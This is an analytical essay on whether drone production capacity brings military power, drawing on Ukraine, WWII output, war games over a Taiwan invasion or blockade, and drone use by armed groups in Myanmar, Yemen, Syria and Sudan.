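Factories are also targets. In April 2024, Ukrainian drones first struck the Alabuga zone, a large site more than a thousand kilometres from Ukraine where Russia makes its version of the Shahed. Russia's launches kept rising, so occasional attacks have not stopped production there. Ukraine has been under much heavier attack, yet its drone output has grown more than tenfold. Small drones need little machinery, so companies can spread assembly over many buildings and move it when the enemy finds one.

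Carbon-fibre plants, battery factories and explosives works are much harder to spread out than assembly workshops. An enemy with a limited number of missiles would probably do more damage by attacking the few plants that make an essential material than by looking for the workshops. Similarly, in 1944 Germany built more aircraft than ever, but Allied bombing cut its synthetic fuel production so much that many couldn't fly. A country that builds its drones in a few enormous factories saves money but loses some of the protection of spreading production out.

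A supplier can stop drone production by withholding parts, as Skydio learned with its batteries. Demand from other industries can have a similar effect, as it did when data centres drove up the price of fibre-optic cable.

A reserve of parts gives some protection against both bombing and export bans. Most parts go out of date more slowly than finished drones, because a motor can be used in many designs and a magnet in even more. If each motor needs ten grams of magnets, the magnets for a year of Ukrainian FPV production would fit on about fourteen lorries.

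## Does drone capacity decide power between states?

If manufacturing capacity brings power, the side that built more weapons should usually have won past wars, and in both world wars it did. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) adds up what each side produced in the Second World War and how many years its soldiers served.

| | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of military service | 106 million | 77 million | 1.4 |
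| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Guns | 1.36 million | 462,000 | 2.9 |
| Armoured vehicles | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

The Allies had about three times as many armoured vehicles as the Axis per year of service. Harrison doubts that the Allies won by fighting better, since British and American troops often lost when numbers and guns were equal.

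But greater production took years to decide the war. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, military skill mattered more than economics. Britain and France, with their empires, had 1.4 times the combined output of Germany, Italy and Japan in 1938, yet France fell in six weeks in 1940. The war became one of attrition only after Germany had failed to take Moscow, and the richer side could then replace its losses and recover from its mistakes.

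In 1913 Britain's colonies, not counting dominions such as Canada, had about the same total income as Britain itself. Britain could use little of the colonies' income against Germany in the First World War, because the colonies were far from the fighting and their people needed most of the income to live on.

Economic size also doesn't determine how many weapons a country builds. The Soviet economy was no bigger than Germany's and shrank after Germany invaded, but Stalin's government devoted an unusually large share of it to weapons. Building more of one weapon isn't enough to win a war. Germany and Austria-Hungary built about 82,000 guns in the First World War, against 60,000 for the main Allies, but lost to a coalition with far more aircraft, machine guns and tanks.

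### Do stronger states usually win?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks historians give production too much credit. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), his 2004 book, *Military Power*, sorts theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle argues that since about 1900 firepower has killed any force that moves in the open, so an army has to master cover, dispersal and suppressing enemy fire before its numbers can help. Iraq had a large, well-equipped army in 1991 and lost it in weeks. According to a review of the book, also titled *Military Power* (2005), he thinks force employment matters as much as size and technology.

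*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) gives material strength more weight. It finds that relative military capability predicts victory in wars between states more strongly and consistently than wealth or democracy does. This is evidence against treating numbers as secondary, but it doesn't show that manufacturing capacity wins wars. The weaker result for wealth suggests that a state gains more from forces it has already built than from forces it could afford to build.

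Indexes of national strength also don't measure whether a state can get its forces to a war. *Deficiency of Disparity* criticises theories that rank states by GDP or by a standard capability index, because these measures leave out readiness and the ability to fight at a distance. One of its examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which Japan beat Russia, a much larger empire that had to supply its army along a single railway across Siberia. Material superiority is therefore a good predictor of who wins a long war between neighbours, but a much worse one when the war is short or fought across a sea.

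### Why drones might make factories matter more

FPV drones fly only once and soon go out of date, so an army that relies on them depends on what its factories delivered in the past few weeks. Autonomy would make output matter even more. Every extra Allied tank or bomber needed a trained crew, but a threefold lead in output of autonomous drones would come much closer to a threefold lead in attacks.

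Drones could also shorten the period in which skill matters more than factories. American car makers needed a year or more to start building aircraft in large numbers in the 1940s. A country with a large electronics industry might expand drone output within months if it had enough explosives, though this would matter only if the war lasted that long.

### Taiwan: which drones can cross the strait?

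Taiwan is a hard case for the argument because China, which has the most manufacturing capacity, would have to attack across 170 kilometres of sea. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The table shows why the total number of drones each side owns is a poor guide to how such a war would go. The first two ranges come from Azhnyuk.

| Type of drone | Range | Launched from mainland China | Launched from Taiwan |
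|---|---|---|---|
| FPV | Up to 40 km | Cannot reach Taiwan | Reaches ships near the coast and troops on the beach |
| Small fixed-wing | 200–300 km | Reaches western Taiwan, where most people live | Reaches across the strait |
| Shahed type | Over 1,000 km | Reaches all of Taiwan and American bases on Okinawa | Reaches Chinese ports and airfields |

Taiwan can use the cheapest drones as soon as an invasion fleet comes close, but China can't use them until it has ships near the coast or troops ashore. Being able to build 100 million FPV drones a year instead of ten million would therefore hardly improve China's ability to cross the strait.

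Once China held a working port, supplying FPV drones would be easy. If each drone weighed four kilograms with its warhead, supplying 25,000 a day, as many as Ukraine uses, would take 100 tonnes of cargo a day, or about ten shipping containers. That is a small part of what an invading army needs. So China's output of short-range drones could matter a great deal in a long battle on the island, but only if the landing had already succeeded.

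In the interview that Noahpinion quotes, Azhnyuk suggests that China could get around the range problem by packing millions of drones onto cargo ships, barges or uncrewed submarines and sending them to "any coastline in the world, be it Taiwan or be it California". One of the biggest container ships could carry about a million larger drones, at 50 to a container and roughly 20,000 containers. But the plan depends on complete surprise. A reader of Noahpinion objected that China couldn't send its factory output to America once a war had started, so only drones already in place would do damage. The reader is right about California, so production before the war would count for much more than production during it.

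### The landing

The Chinese navy's landing ships can carry about 19,000 troops in one trip, according to an estimate cited in *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Allies landed 156,000 troops on the first day in Normandy. In *How China Can Take a Port in Taiwan* (November 2026), Sayers and Spencer-Churchill likewise judged that the navy could not land enough marines near the main ports to withstand Taiwan's counter-attacks.

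China is working on the problem. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armour, equipment for unloading without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases. Counting only naval landing ships therefore understates what China could carry, though a ferry full of vehicles is an easier target than a warship.

Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to meet such a fleet with tens of thousands of drones, along with mines, missiles and mobile air defences. They call this a "hellscape", a term from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region. The strategy, known as denial, is to stop China from landing enough troops to conquer the island, which would not require Taiwan to defeat China's armed forces as a whole.

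By one estimate, a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. That is about 40 drones per ship, or $2 million at $50,000 per drone. If a Harpoon costs $1.5 million, the missiles cost nearly $11 million for each of the other seven ships. This comparison overstates the drones' advantage because a Harpoon does more damage. The drones also help the missiles get through by using up the fleet's interceptors.

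Suppose the invasion needed 1,000 ships and landing craft, and Taiwan had to launch 40 long-range drones to hit each one. It would need 40,000 drones, costing $2 billion. Taiwan's government has proposed spending about five times that on domestically made weapons in its special defence budget. The calculation is crude, since one hit may not stop a ship and China would bomb the launch sites. But the number of drones Taiwan needs depends mainly on how many ships China sends, which China can't increase by building more drones.

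China's drones could still affect the landing by attacking Taiwan's drone crews. Autonomy would help China most here, because a basic Shahed can't follow a lorry that moves after each launch. A drone that searched for lorries itself might find it, and China could send thousands of such drones from the mainland. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study by the American research organisation CNA, reviews Chinese military writing from 2020 to 2024 and finds strong interest in using autonomous swarms to invade or blockade Taiwan.

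Taiwan has far fewer drones than it would need. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, which Ukraine would use in about nine hours. The government wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028, enough for a week at Ukraine's rate. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* reports plans to buy more than 200,000 drones and over 1,000 drone boats between 2026 and 2033. That averages about 25,000 drones a year. If stored drones lost 5 per cent of their value each month, the stock would never be worth more than about 40,000 new ones.

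Taiwan's forces are also only beginning to practise with these weapons. They held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drone in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that a separate project on autonomous swarms has finished flight simulations and is moving on to trials over the sea.

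### War games and the blockade

War games give conflicting results on who would gain most from drones. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes games run by the US Air Force and others in which swarms of cheap, networked drones were decisive in Taiwan's defence. But CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), which combined a tabletop exercise with studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, concluded that China was better placed to use drones than either Taiwan or the United States. The results probably differ partly because the Air Force gave its players drones that it hoped to buy, while CNAS looked at what each country already had.

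CNAS also used Ukraine to warn Americans who hope to win by innovating, because Russia had increased drone production in a way Ukraine could not match. That judgement now looks outdated for FPV drones, since by mid-2026 Ukraine claimed to have 1.5 times as many as Russia. CNAS is still right that American forces would have to operate from far away, so their drones need long range and will cost more. The Atlantic Council, which held a war game on underwater drones in November 2025, thought they would be particularly useful to American forces if they had a range of over 1,000 kilometres.

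CNAS suggests that the United States consider storing short-range drones on Taiwan before a war, despite the risk of provoking China. But the United States has a poor record of delivering weapons. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* puts the backlog of American arms for Taiwan at roughly $32 billion.

China might blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 runs of a war game set in 2028, in which China tries to stop merchant ships from reaching the island. In 19 runs the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate, from boarding ships to attacking bases in Japan and mainland China. In five others the players decided this themselves. Each turn covered a week, and a model calculated which ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could produce with their cargo.

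With no imports, Taiwan ran out of coal in the ninth week and its electricity fell to 20 per cent of normal, enough only for emergency services. In one run, China attacked shipping offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys, and electricity dropped to 35 per cent of normal before recovering fully by the twentieth week. The defenders lost more than 100 merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and China's military losses were comparable.

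The game was mainly about ships and fuel, but it implies that Taiwan could not expand drone production during a war as Ukraine did. Ukraine multiplied its output because parts, fuel and money kept arriving across its land borders. Taiwan has no land border, and its factories could not expand on a fifth of their usual electricity. An earlier CSIS game about an invasion led to a similar warning. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reports it as saying that there is no "Ukraine model" for Taiwan. The United States would have to fight as well as send supplies. China was unlikely to succeed in that game, but both sides suffered heavy losses, according to Wang's *China unlikely to seize Taiwan in invasion*.

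China's capacity to build drones would help it much more in a blockade than in a landing. The CSIS team expected Taiwan to have great difficulty supplying electricity if China bombed its power grid as Russia has bombed Ukraine's. Even basic long-range drones could carry out these strikes, and China could launch them from its own territory for months. Taiwanese drones that can sink landing craft near the beach would do little to help gas tankers reach port safely. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst who took part in the CSIS discussion, made the same point about the weapons Americans have urged Taiwan to buy against an invasion.

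China's drone capacity therefore gives it more power to punish Taiwan than to conquer it. Taiwan might surrender under that pressure, but Ukraine has endured years of drone raids without surrendering.

### Do drones favour attack or defence?

Drones seem to favour defenders on land because an attacker has to cross open ground and then occupy it. So Wesley, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks air attacks of any kind can wear down an enemy but can't decide a war.

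The same seems to be true near a coast. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet its drone boats have sunk large Russian warships in the Black Sea. Russia's greater ability to build ships did not help it much there.

Drones have also helped attackers. When Azerbaijan attacked in 2020, it used drones to destroy Armenia's air defences. In Libya, according to CNAS, Chinese-made drones supported an offensive against Tripoli in 2019, and Turkish drones then helped the government defeat it. In both wars the winner controlled the air and the enemy had few defences against drones. When both sides have many drones and reasonable defences, as in Ukraine, the advantage has mostly gone to the side holding its position.

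If that continues, a smaller producer can resist conquest with far fewer drones than its enemy has. It needs enough to stop the attacks the enemy can make, which also depend on troops, vehicles and ships. But the larger producer could still bomb the defender's cities every night unless the defender also has enough interceptors.

### Other limits on the larger producer

Nuclear weapons limit what any conventional force can win. In the Second World War, the Allies built 370,000 combat aircraft and four atomic bombs, two of which destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A nuclear state about to lose its capital to a drone army could threaten to destroy its attacker's cities. No lead in drone production would make it safe to conquer Russia, China or the United States.

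Drones can be used on a large scale without provoking a nuclear response. Noahpinion reported in May 2026 that over 1,000 Ukrainian drones had just attacked Moscow, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. Ukraine and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, so they can't threaten nuclear retaliation against drone attacks.

Nuclear weapons could even make factories more valuable by deterring attacks on them. Allied bombers attacked German industry for years, but an American president might hesitate to bomb factories in China, which could retaliate against American cities. Only the most escalated of the CSIS scenarios included American attacks on the mainland. If each side leaves the other's factories alone, the side with more capacity can keep producing throughout the war.

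Aircraft and warships also limit what cheap drones can do. A small electric drone can't catch a fighter, and a drone with a fighter's speed and range would cost nearly as much as a fighter. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to be able to send at least 100 fighter sorties over Taiwan every two hours, or 1,200 a day if it could keep that up. Their plan therefore needs surface-to-air missiles to keep the aircraft away from the drone crews. A country that spent its whole budget on FPV drones would have no such protection. This is a good argument against relying only on drones, but it gives China's rivals little advantage, because China also builds ships, missiles and aircraft in large numbers.

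Allies can make up for one country's lack of capacity. Harrison thinks his figures understate the Allied advantage in both world wars, because the Allies pooled their economies and planning better than their enemies did. Taiwanese and Polish drone companies agreed in December 2025 to build a supply chain without China. NATO's combined economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, so in a long war its members could probably outproduce Russia if they converted enough industry. A quick attack on a small member would be more dangerous, since Russia already has the drones and the experience.

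But pooling works only if the allies' factories don't all depend on the same outside supplier. If ten countries assemble drones with Chinese motors, a Chinese export ban can stop production in all ten. Supplies also have to reach the ally that is fighting, and it is much easier to supply Poland than Taiwan.

The last objection is that Ukraine has had more FPV drones than Russia for much of 2026 and still hasn't won. In the attrition model with factories, a side with 1.5 times the enemy's output needs about 160 days to exhaust an equally good enemy if each drone destroys one enemy drone every hundred days. At a tenth of that rate, it needs more than four years. So the lack of a quick victory does not refute the argument, but a prediction that could take four years to come true is hard to test.

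The comparison also leaves out soldiers, shells and long-range drones, and Russia still has more of all three. If Ukraine's FPV drones explain the stalemate, drone production has had a large effect on the war but has not decided it.

### Power without fighting

A country that makes parts for other countries' drones can influence their wars without joining them. Ukraine and Russia both rely on Chinese components. Suppose Chinese officials refused enough export licences to halve motor sales to Ukraine but kept supplying Russia, and Ukraine could find no other source. Ukraine's output would fall from about 8.5 million FPV drones a year to 4.25 million, and Russia could then outproduce it by building its planned 7.3 million.

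If China stopped selling drone motors to Ukraine, Ukraine would buy some through other countries and pay more for the rest. But even a partial cut could hurt Ukraine during an offensive, and China might win concessions just by threatening one. China could also put pressure on Russia. Urbanski suggests in his RUSI commentary that Russia might trade data from its drone war for components, which would give China's army some of the combat experience it lacks.

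China's leverage as a supplier of drone parts weakens when China uses it. After it cut off Skydio's batteries and restricted magnet exports, buyers of Chinese parts had a much stronger reason to pay for alternatives. China probably gains most by keeping parts cheap, leaving buyers worried about a ban, and imposing one only when the stakes are high enough to justify losing the market. Its leverage would also shrink if buyers had large reserves of parts.

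A country doesn't have to be the largest producer to gain influence by supplying weapons. Turkey had far less industry than China, but it was willing to take a side in Libya and could deliver in time. The drones and air defences it sent to the Libyan government in late 2019 helped to save Tripoli. Urbanski hopes Europe could gain similar influence by building AI-enabled robots that the United States needs and trading them for access to American AI or the right to build air defences locally.

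Visible capacity might also prevent a war by convincing an enemy that it would lose, but it did not deter Germany and Japan in the world wars. They attacked countries with much larger combined economies because they planned to win before those economies could mobilise. A government that hoped to defeat Taiwan quickly today would pay more attention to the drones already in Taiwan's warehouses than to the number Taiwan's allies could build in three years.

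Building up a defence can also be dangerous until it is complete. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, Xi Jinping wants his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, a year before Taiwan hopes to be producing 180,000 drones annually. If Chinese leaders believed that Taiwan's plan would succeed, they would have some reason to attack before it did. Taiwan could reduce the danger by buying finished drones abroad while its own factories expand.

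It is hard to know whether such measures work. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet until 2018, complained in the CSIS discussion that officials credit deterrence whenever an attack doesn't happen, without studying why it didn't.

Drone capacity may also embolden the country that has it. CNAS cites researchers who argue that uncrewed weapons make war more tempting by lowering its cost, though they may also reduce the risk of escalation, perhaps because a government feels less pressure to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot. An invasion of Taiwan would still put tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers on ships, so drones would do little to keep Chinese casualties low. Bombarding the island from the mainland would risk far fewer soldiers, so a large stock of long-range drones is more likely to tempt China to bombard Taiwan than to invade it.

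## Do cheap drones favour armed groups or the states they fight?

Hammes argued that low prices spread precise firepower to small groups, which counts against the view that armed groups without factories will lose ground. Destroying a particular bunker from the air used to take an air force, which only states could afford. Davis calculates that a GPS receiver costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980, when one American military receiver cost as much, in today's money, as a typical house in Mississippi. On this argument, armed groups that can order drones online should win more ground from states than such groups used to.

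The rival claim is that armed groups keep this advantage only until the state has drones too. After that, the side with factories or a state supplier can replace lost drones faster, so it can field more of them.

If Hammes is right, armed groups that buy drones on the open market should keep their gains after the government catches up. Otherwise, they should lose those gains, and fastest where a neighbouring state blocks their purchases. A victory won with drones from a foreign government is harder to classify, because it shows how valuable a state supplier is but not that states are getting stronger relative to armed groups.

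### Myanmar's resistance gets an air force

The war in Myanmar is the best test, because the armed groups were attacking with drones more than two years before the military bought drones in bulk. The military overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and crushed the protests that followed. Many young people then formed militias, called People's Defence Forces, and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the central government for decades.

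Many of Myanmar's new militias had almost no guns or ammunition, according to *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). But Chinese agricultural drones were already common in the country, and the militias could order more online and bring them in from Thailand or China. *The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, dates their first drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025, ACLED had counted more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes, with all strikes on one place in one day counted as one.

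The most successful use of these drones came in October 2023, when three ethnic armies launched an offensive called Operation 1027. Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup and is now president, said the rebels had dropped more than 25,000 bombs from drones, Reuters reported. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* reports that the rebels overran around 180 bases within a few weeks. That is about 140 bombs per base, if all of them fell on captured bases. The rebels also had heavy artillery and had prepared for months, so drones were not the only reason for their success.

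The rebels may not have needed many drones for the offensive, because an agricultural drone can drop its bombs and return for more. If each one carried four bombs and made 25 flights before the rebels lost it, 250 drones could have dropped all 25,000 bombs. At the 2023 price of about $3,000 each, they would have cost $750,000. Delivering as many warheads with single-use $500 FPV drones would have cost $12.5 million.

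### How the military caught up

Myanmar's military began buying Chinese commercial drones in early 2024. Arnold describes a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones, which would have cost between $6 million and $19 million at the prices ACLED gives for 2023 and 2025. A government with oil and gas revenue can afford that. Ukraine uses as many drones in two or three hours, though most of Ukraine's are smaller and fly only once. So a few thousand drones were enough to change the contest in Myanmar.

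The military also learned to stop the resistance's drones. By mid-2025 almost all its major bases had better jammers, with a range of up to a kilometre. These could block four radio channels, while most resistance drones could use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming, a loss that would be negligible for Ukraine.

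China then made the drones harder to replace. In September 2024 the military asked China to block exports of drones and parts to the resistance, and Arnold reports that China began a crackdown that November. The price of an agricultural drone rose from $3,000 to $6,250, although ACLED also blames inflation and a weaker currency.

The balance of attacks has since reversed. By May 2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by the military, about a quarter of the resistance's total. Myanmar Peace Monitor counted 40 strikes by the military and 12 by the People's Defence Forces in the first eight weeks of 2026 (*Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar*, 2026). The two organisations count differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

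This is good evidence that the better-supplied side ends up with more drones. It is weaker evidence that manufacturing capacity matters, because the military and the resistance both bought their drones from Chinese industry, and the military's advantage was that China was willing to keep selling to it.

### Territory in 2026

Myanmar's military has retaken a larger share of the towns it lost than of the territory. ISP-Myanmar's *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) reports that the military had lost 101 towns since the coup and recaptured 22 of them by the end of June 2026. It had retaken only 8.86 per cent of the lost territory, or about 24,000 square kilometres, which left roughly 248,000 square kilometres, or 37 per cent of the country, outside its control.

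ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 27 towns recaptured by July, and reports that the resistance is returning from large offensives to guerrilla warfare. ACLED expects the military to keep its advantage for now but considers a decisive victory unlikely. By ISP-Myanmar's count, the military retook eight towns in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would need another five years to retake the remaining 79, even if it lost no more.

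The stronger ethnic armies can still take territory. DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reported in late November that the Kachin Independence Army had captured a military outpost and cut a supply route from Mandalay, the country's second-largest city.

Some of these armies can also jam drones. In September 2026, the Arakan Army, based in the western state of Rakhine, brought down the military's drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. An armed group with enough money and territory can evidently use some of the methods that the military used against the smaller militias.

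### How much of this was due to drones?

The military's recovery had several causes. It carried out 1,134 air strikes with crewed aircraft in the first five months of 2025, compared with 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023. The 2025 figure is about twice the total of all its recorded drone strikes up to then. However, ACLED classes strikes during active fighting as battles, so neither total shows how much drones or jets contributed at the front. In May 2026 Development Media Group reported that, according to a monitoring group, air strikes were the military's main method of retaking territory. Drones made those strikes more effective by finding targets for the jets.

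Conscription provided the infantry that attacked after the strikes. The military started drafting young people in February 2024 and took in 70,000 to 80,000 recruits by late 2025, according to Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones*. That is more than half of its estimated strength of 134,000. Rebels who defended the village of Pazun Myaung in October 2025 described a week of artillery and drone strikes, followed by wave after wave of soldiers. One said commanders seemed to be forcing some of the soldiers forward at gunpoint.

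ISP-Myanmar attributes only three of the 22 recaptured towns to Chinese mediation, and the other 19 to military offensives. But China also weakened the groups those offensives defeated. It pressed the United Wa State Army, the best-armed group on the border, to stop supplying weapons to other groups. A leader of the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, one of the three armies behind Operation 1027, said a lack of ammunition and money had forced it into a ceasefire. The BBC concludes that Kyaukme and Hsipaw, two towns on the road to the Chinese border, fell mainly because China backed the military.

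Comparing regions helps to separate these causes. The Arakan Army held nearly all of Rakhine at the end of 2025, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*, although the military has the same kinds of aircraft and drones there. In Karen State, on the Thai border, the military reopened an important trade road without a Chinese-brokered ceasefire. The Karen National Union blames its loss of the road on the military's conscripts and drones, and on betrayal by other Karen militias. So the military's new forces can retake a road without China's help, but they have not been enough to defeat a strong ethnic army.

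The order of events also suggests that buying drones was not decisive. The military had begun buying them and conscripting soldiers by February 2024, yet the resistance seized nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of that year. The military may have needed time to train people. But it recovered after China had restricted supplies and arranged ceasefires, so Chinese pressure and conscription probably did more than the new drones to change who held territory. Jamming may also have mattered more than the military's own drones, because the military already had an air force, while drones were the resistance's only means of attacking from the air.

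Myanmar's military sometimes uses drones to avoid problems it has had with infantry and artillery. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that the military turned to FPV drones near the Thai border in November, after heavy infantry losses and after stray artillery shells had landed in Thailand. It also uses motorised paragliders as a cheap crewed alternative to drones. The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction* (2026) cites ACLED figures of two incidents involving these aircraft in 2024 and 353 in 2025. The paragliders are slow and easy to shoot down, so they work best against villages and militias without suitable guns.

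### Yemen, Syria and Sudan

The Houthis have kept their supplies coming better than Myanmar's militias have. They control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the country's population. *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile* (Abdelrahman, 2026) traces their arsenal to weapons captured from the Yemeni army, Iranian help and Chinese components. According to XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, they now make many of their own weapons from imported parts and have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away.

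More than 80 per cent of the Houthi-bound goods that authorities seized in 2024 and 2025 were materials for making weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026). However, seizures are not a random sample of shipments. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) says seizures increased mainly because American and Israeli attacks had closed Houthi ports, which diverted cargo through the port of Aden. Parts that look like ordinary trade goods may be more common on that route than finished missiles.

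Assembling weapons locally has not made the Houthis self-sufficient. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* examined more than 800 missile and drone parts from ships intercepted in the Red Sea and found that Iran was still supplying the group. Buying from China reduces the Houthis' dependence on Iran but makes them dependent on Chinese suppliers. Many of the parts have civilian uses, and the Century Foundation, an American think tank, found in *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* that some of the traders who carry them may not know what they will be used for.

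The Houthis' weapons have given them far more influence than their economy could. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia and Yemen's government began a campaign to drive them back from the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. A month later, the AP journalist Sam Metz (2026) reported in *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with more Chinese supplies* that they were still doing serious damage to one of the region's best-equipped militaries. In November the UN Security Council unanimously agreed measures to stop their drone and missile production, according to Kossaify (2026) in *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. However, missiles account for part of this success, and the Houthis govern and tax millions of people, so their experience is a poor guide to what a small militia could do.

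The Syrian offensive of late 2024 was too short for manufacturing capacity to affect the outcome. The rebels attacked on 27 November, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive, had a drone unit with workshops in the north-western province of Idlib. According to American press reports, Ukraine had also sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 operators a few weeks before the attack.

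The Syrian rebels' drones hit commanders and vehicles behind the front, which probably helped to spread panic. But many government soldiers were badly paid conscripts who gave up without much of a fight. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that had helped to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power. The government's defeat is therefore weak evidence that drones alone can bring down a government. It is good evidence that access to factories can't save an army that won't fight, because the government had drones too and its allies Russia and Iran made them in large numbers.

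Both sides in Sudan's civil war have depended on foreign suppliers for drones. The war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that the previous government had built up. The army obtained Iranian and Turkish drones, which helped it recapture Khartoum, the capital, by March 2025. The RSF has used Chinese-made long-range drones that investigators believe came through the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the RSF.

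In May 2025, RSF drones attacked Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, for several days, although the city was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest territory the RSF held. That October, the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in the western region of Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. Drones let each side attack places that had been safe, but infantry, artillery and hunger contributed much to the fall of El Fasher.

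| War | Source of the armed group's drones | Source of the state's drones | Known numbers | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Open market, with local assembly | Mostly China, with Russian help | 2,000–3,000 in the military's first large purchase | Helped the group first, then the state |
| Yemen | Local assembly from imported parts, with Iranian help | Imports, alongside a large crewed air force | Stock unknown; over 800 missile and drone parts recovered in 2024–25 | Helped the Houthis withstand richer enemies |
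| Syria, 2024 | Local workshops and some from Ukraine | Russia and Iran | About 150 reportedly from Ukraine | Sped up an offensive that had other causes |
| Sudan | Chinese-made, reportedly through the Emirates | Iran and Turkey | Neither side publishes totals | Extended both sides' reach |

The armed groups in the table all needed a supplier that an enemy could not easily cut off, but none needed a factory that could match a large state's output. Low prices spread firepower, as Hammes expected, but they also make armed groups depend on whoever controls the border or the shipping route. This gives outside governments considerable influence over which groups succeed, and China has used that influence to help the military in Myanmar.

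### Can guerrillas still hide?

Guerrillas have traditionally survived by hiding, either in forests and mountains or among civilians. Cheap cameras on drones make it much harder to hide in forests and mountains, even at night. In the fight for Bhamo, a town in northern Myanmar, the military's thermal and night-vision drones greatly slowed the Kachin Independence Army's advance, according to ACLED.

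If one small drone could watch ten square kilometres, the military would need about 24,800 in the air at once to cover all the territory it does not control. With half-hour flights, that would take about 1.2 million flights a day. Larger drones can stay up for many hours, which would reduce the number of flights, but they cost far more. Cheap surveillance is therefore most useful along roads and around towns, which is also where the military has regained most ground.

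Fighters can also hide among civilians, because a camera can show a person clearly without showing whether that person is a fighter. Suppose a district of 100,000 people includes 1,000 fighters, and software correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters but mistakes 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters. It would mark 950 fighters and 1,980 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it marked would be civilians. Following people for weeks or combining video with phone records could reduce these errors, but fighters can leave their phones at home and keep their weapons elsewhere.

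Killing the wrong people can also strengthen the group. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, add recruitment to the attrition equations by letting harm to civilians bring in new fighters. In a simple version of this idea, a campaign of strikes shrinks the group only if

fighters killed > civilians killed × recruits gained per civilian death

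ACLED's figures for Myanmar give a rough idea of that threshold. Up to May 2025, the military's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. Assuming the other 33 were all fighters, the resistance gained more fighters than it lost if the strikes produced more than about one recruit for every five civilians killed. The figures exclude deaths during battles, when drones probably kill a larger share of fighters, so the true threshold is likely to be higher.

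As civilian deaths rise, recruitment in the model can level off when a group runs out of people to recruit or weapons to give them. Recruitment can also fall if frightened communities turn against the group or lose the means to support it, and the paper cites brutal campaigns in Guatemala and El Salvador as examples. The paper also cautions that evidence linking civilian deaths to recruitment is mixed. So a government can lose a war against guerrillas by using more firepower, but it may still win if it is willing to kill or expel enough people.

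### What full autonomy would change

Autonomy would help Myanmar's resistance mainly by making its drones harder to jam. Its fighters have learned to fly drones from online videos, so a shortage of pilots has probably held them back less than the loss of radio contact near military bases. With drones that needed no radio link, they could attack those bases again.

Fibre-optic cable offers some of the same benefit today. Thairath (2026) reports that a resistance FPV drone, possibly guided by cable, hit a military helicopter over the Magway region in June. The drone cost tens of thousands of baht and the helicopter several hundred million, roughly ten thousand times as much.

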